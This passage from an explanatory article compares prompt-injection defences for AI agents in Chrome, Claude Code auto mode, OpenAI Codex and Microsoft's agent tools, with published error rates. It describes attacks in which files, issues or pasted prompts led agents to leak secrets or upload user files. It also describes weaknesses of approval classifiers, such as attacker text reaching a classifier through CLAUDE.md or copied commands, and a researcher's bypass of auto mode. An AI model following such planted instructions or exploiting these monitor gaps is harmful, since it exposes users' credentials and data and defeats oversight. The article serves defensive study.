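3. If the critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. Otherwise the main model receives feedback and plans again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

Chrome hides untrusted text from the model that can veto actions, but the main model, which chooses the actions, still reads it. If that model is hijacked, it can still propose any action.

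A similar check, also without access to page content, decides which websites are relevant to the task. Google's full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, which limits where data from one site can go. The first release tracked only the second list. Ordinary code also prevents the model from visiting web addresses it has made up, because these could contain private data. Google Cloud has since described the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. Parker does not report attack success rates or false alarms for any of these defences.

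Claude Code's auto mode has a similar check. Another model, the classifier, makes most of the approval decisions that the user would otherwise be asked to make. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results, where most injections arrive, and the agent's explanations, because a misbehaving agent could write a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action.

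For example, suppose a file contains an instruction to send the contents of `.env`, which often holds passwords and keys, to an outside address "for validation", and the main model follows it. The classifier can block the attempt without reading the file, because the user never asked to send secrets to an outside address.

### What a blind checker can't tell

Hiding text from the classifier prevents that text from influencing it, but may also remove information needed to judge whether an action is right. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to cancel their job on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The call is correct if the agent found that number by looking up the user's jobs, but it may cancel a colleague's work if the agent guessed from a similar name. The classifier receives the same call either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation and instructs the classifier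 to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. This is safer than assuming the user authorised it, but it blocks some correct actions.

A blind checker also seems poorly suited to catching false data in a legitimate call. If the user asks an agent to pay a bill and an attacker has changed the account number, the call still looks like the payment the user requested. A label like CaMeL's, showing that the number came from an outsider's email, would help without exposing the checker to the email.

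When Anthropic also showed the classifier the tool results and the main model's messages, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Facts from a trusted source worked better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of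 those it had previously caught. Claude Code itself supplies one of these facts by running a status command before the agent discards any work, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

Untrusted text can still reach the classifier. It reads the commands that the main model writes, and a hijacked model could copy an attacker's words into one. Anthropic documents that the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that often comes with a project. An attacker who can edit that file may be able to address the classifier directly, although Claude Code normally asks users whether they trust a new folder. Anthropic's promise to remove tool results covers only the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the checking instead, which the promise doesn't cover.

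By contrast, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, that sees relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the proposed action. The reviewer could therefore check where job abc123 came from, but hostile text in those outputs can also reach it. Codex uses the reviewer only when an action would leave its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks and that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, but neither figure measures how many attacks the reviewer catches.

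### How well the checks work

Anthropic's classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons about anything it flagged. Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system:

| Test | Quick decision alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unwanted actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
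| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't approved overwriting the project's shared history. It isn't clear that seeing the tool results would have helped here, because the classifier misinterpreted the user's own words.

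Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But with auto mode off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so the models' own resistance left the classifier almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, and auto mode separately scans tool results for injections, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of a blind checker. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on. A checker that sees tool outputs can therefore stop many attacks, but the two models differ too much for the test to show which kind of checker is better.

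According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past Claude Code's auto mode in August 2026, succeeding in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. By his paraphrase, Anthropic replied that the mode relies on a best-effort classifier and isn't a security guarantee.

The case for the classifier is stronger when it is compared with human reviewers. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption in the SPIDES tests that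 users recognise every unsafe request.

### Labels in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft announced FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Once a developer turns FIDES on and labels the data sources, the framework hides every untrusted tool result from the main model by default and lets a quarantined reader process it. Microsoft says the main model works from summaries, so an attacker's words may still reach it through a summary, and the policy checks then have to stop any harmful call.

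Microsoft turns hiding off in its main example. A public GitHub issue contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The main model reads the issue and may follow them, and the framework lets it open the file. But the file's private label then applies to the whole conversation, so the policy check blocks the public comment unless the user approves it. Microsoft considers this sufficient for some agents, because hiding text requires a second model call and makes an agent harder to debug.

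If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public. This default is risky because leaving an email tool unlabeled would remove the protection against hostile emails. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes related prototypes built with GitHub. GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted, on the assumption that no attacker can write in a private repository. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can combine these labels into one for the whole conversation and check selected GitHub tools against it. It doesn't yet cover every tool or support other servers.

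Copilot CLI doesn't hide text from its model, so it resembles the basic agent in Costa and colleagues' experiments, which completed about half as many tasks with checks on as with them off. Copilot CLI can ask the user about a forbidden call, which should let it complete some tasks it would otherwise fail, but this relies on the user's judgement. Microsoft published no measurements of attacks or completed tasks for either the framework or the prototypes.

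### Why companies rely on other defences

Anthropic says its products rely first on limits to the agent's environment, with trained resistance and classifiers as additional layers. One reason is that, besides hostile text, it also wants to contain harmful requests from users and damage the model might do while trying to help. If passwords never enter the sandbox, the agent can't leak them from there, whatever the cause.

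Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which hiding tool results would not have helped. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker's text arrived as the user's own request, which a separated planner would also have read. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the transfer, although a confidentiality label on the credentials might also have blocked it.

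Sandboxes can also let attacks through. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. A malicious file contained an attacker's access key and instructions for Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, much as COBRA allowed harmful requests to permitted sites when it had no sitemap. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the virtual machine's own access token.

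A filter Anthropic had written itself failed, but the established sandboxing software did not. Anthropic therefore advises caution with custom security components. CaMeL's interpreter is one such component.

OpenAI also treats prompt injection as a lasting problem that, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, December 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through believable requests. A filter that looks for obvious commands will miss many of these. OpenAI combines several partial defences, including a check on the web addresses that an agent opens. It claims only that this check prevents private data from leaking through the address itself, not that it makes the page safe to read.

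Google's reasons are partly practical. Parker explains that it is hard to set the right restrictions before seeing how they affect people's tasks, so Chrome began with the simpler list of permitted sites. Google plans to adjust the rules to reduce unnecessary interruptions and improve security. Parker doesn't report how many tasks Chrome's agent would complete if full separation kept its main model from reading the pages.
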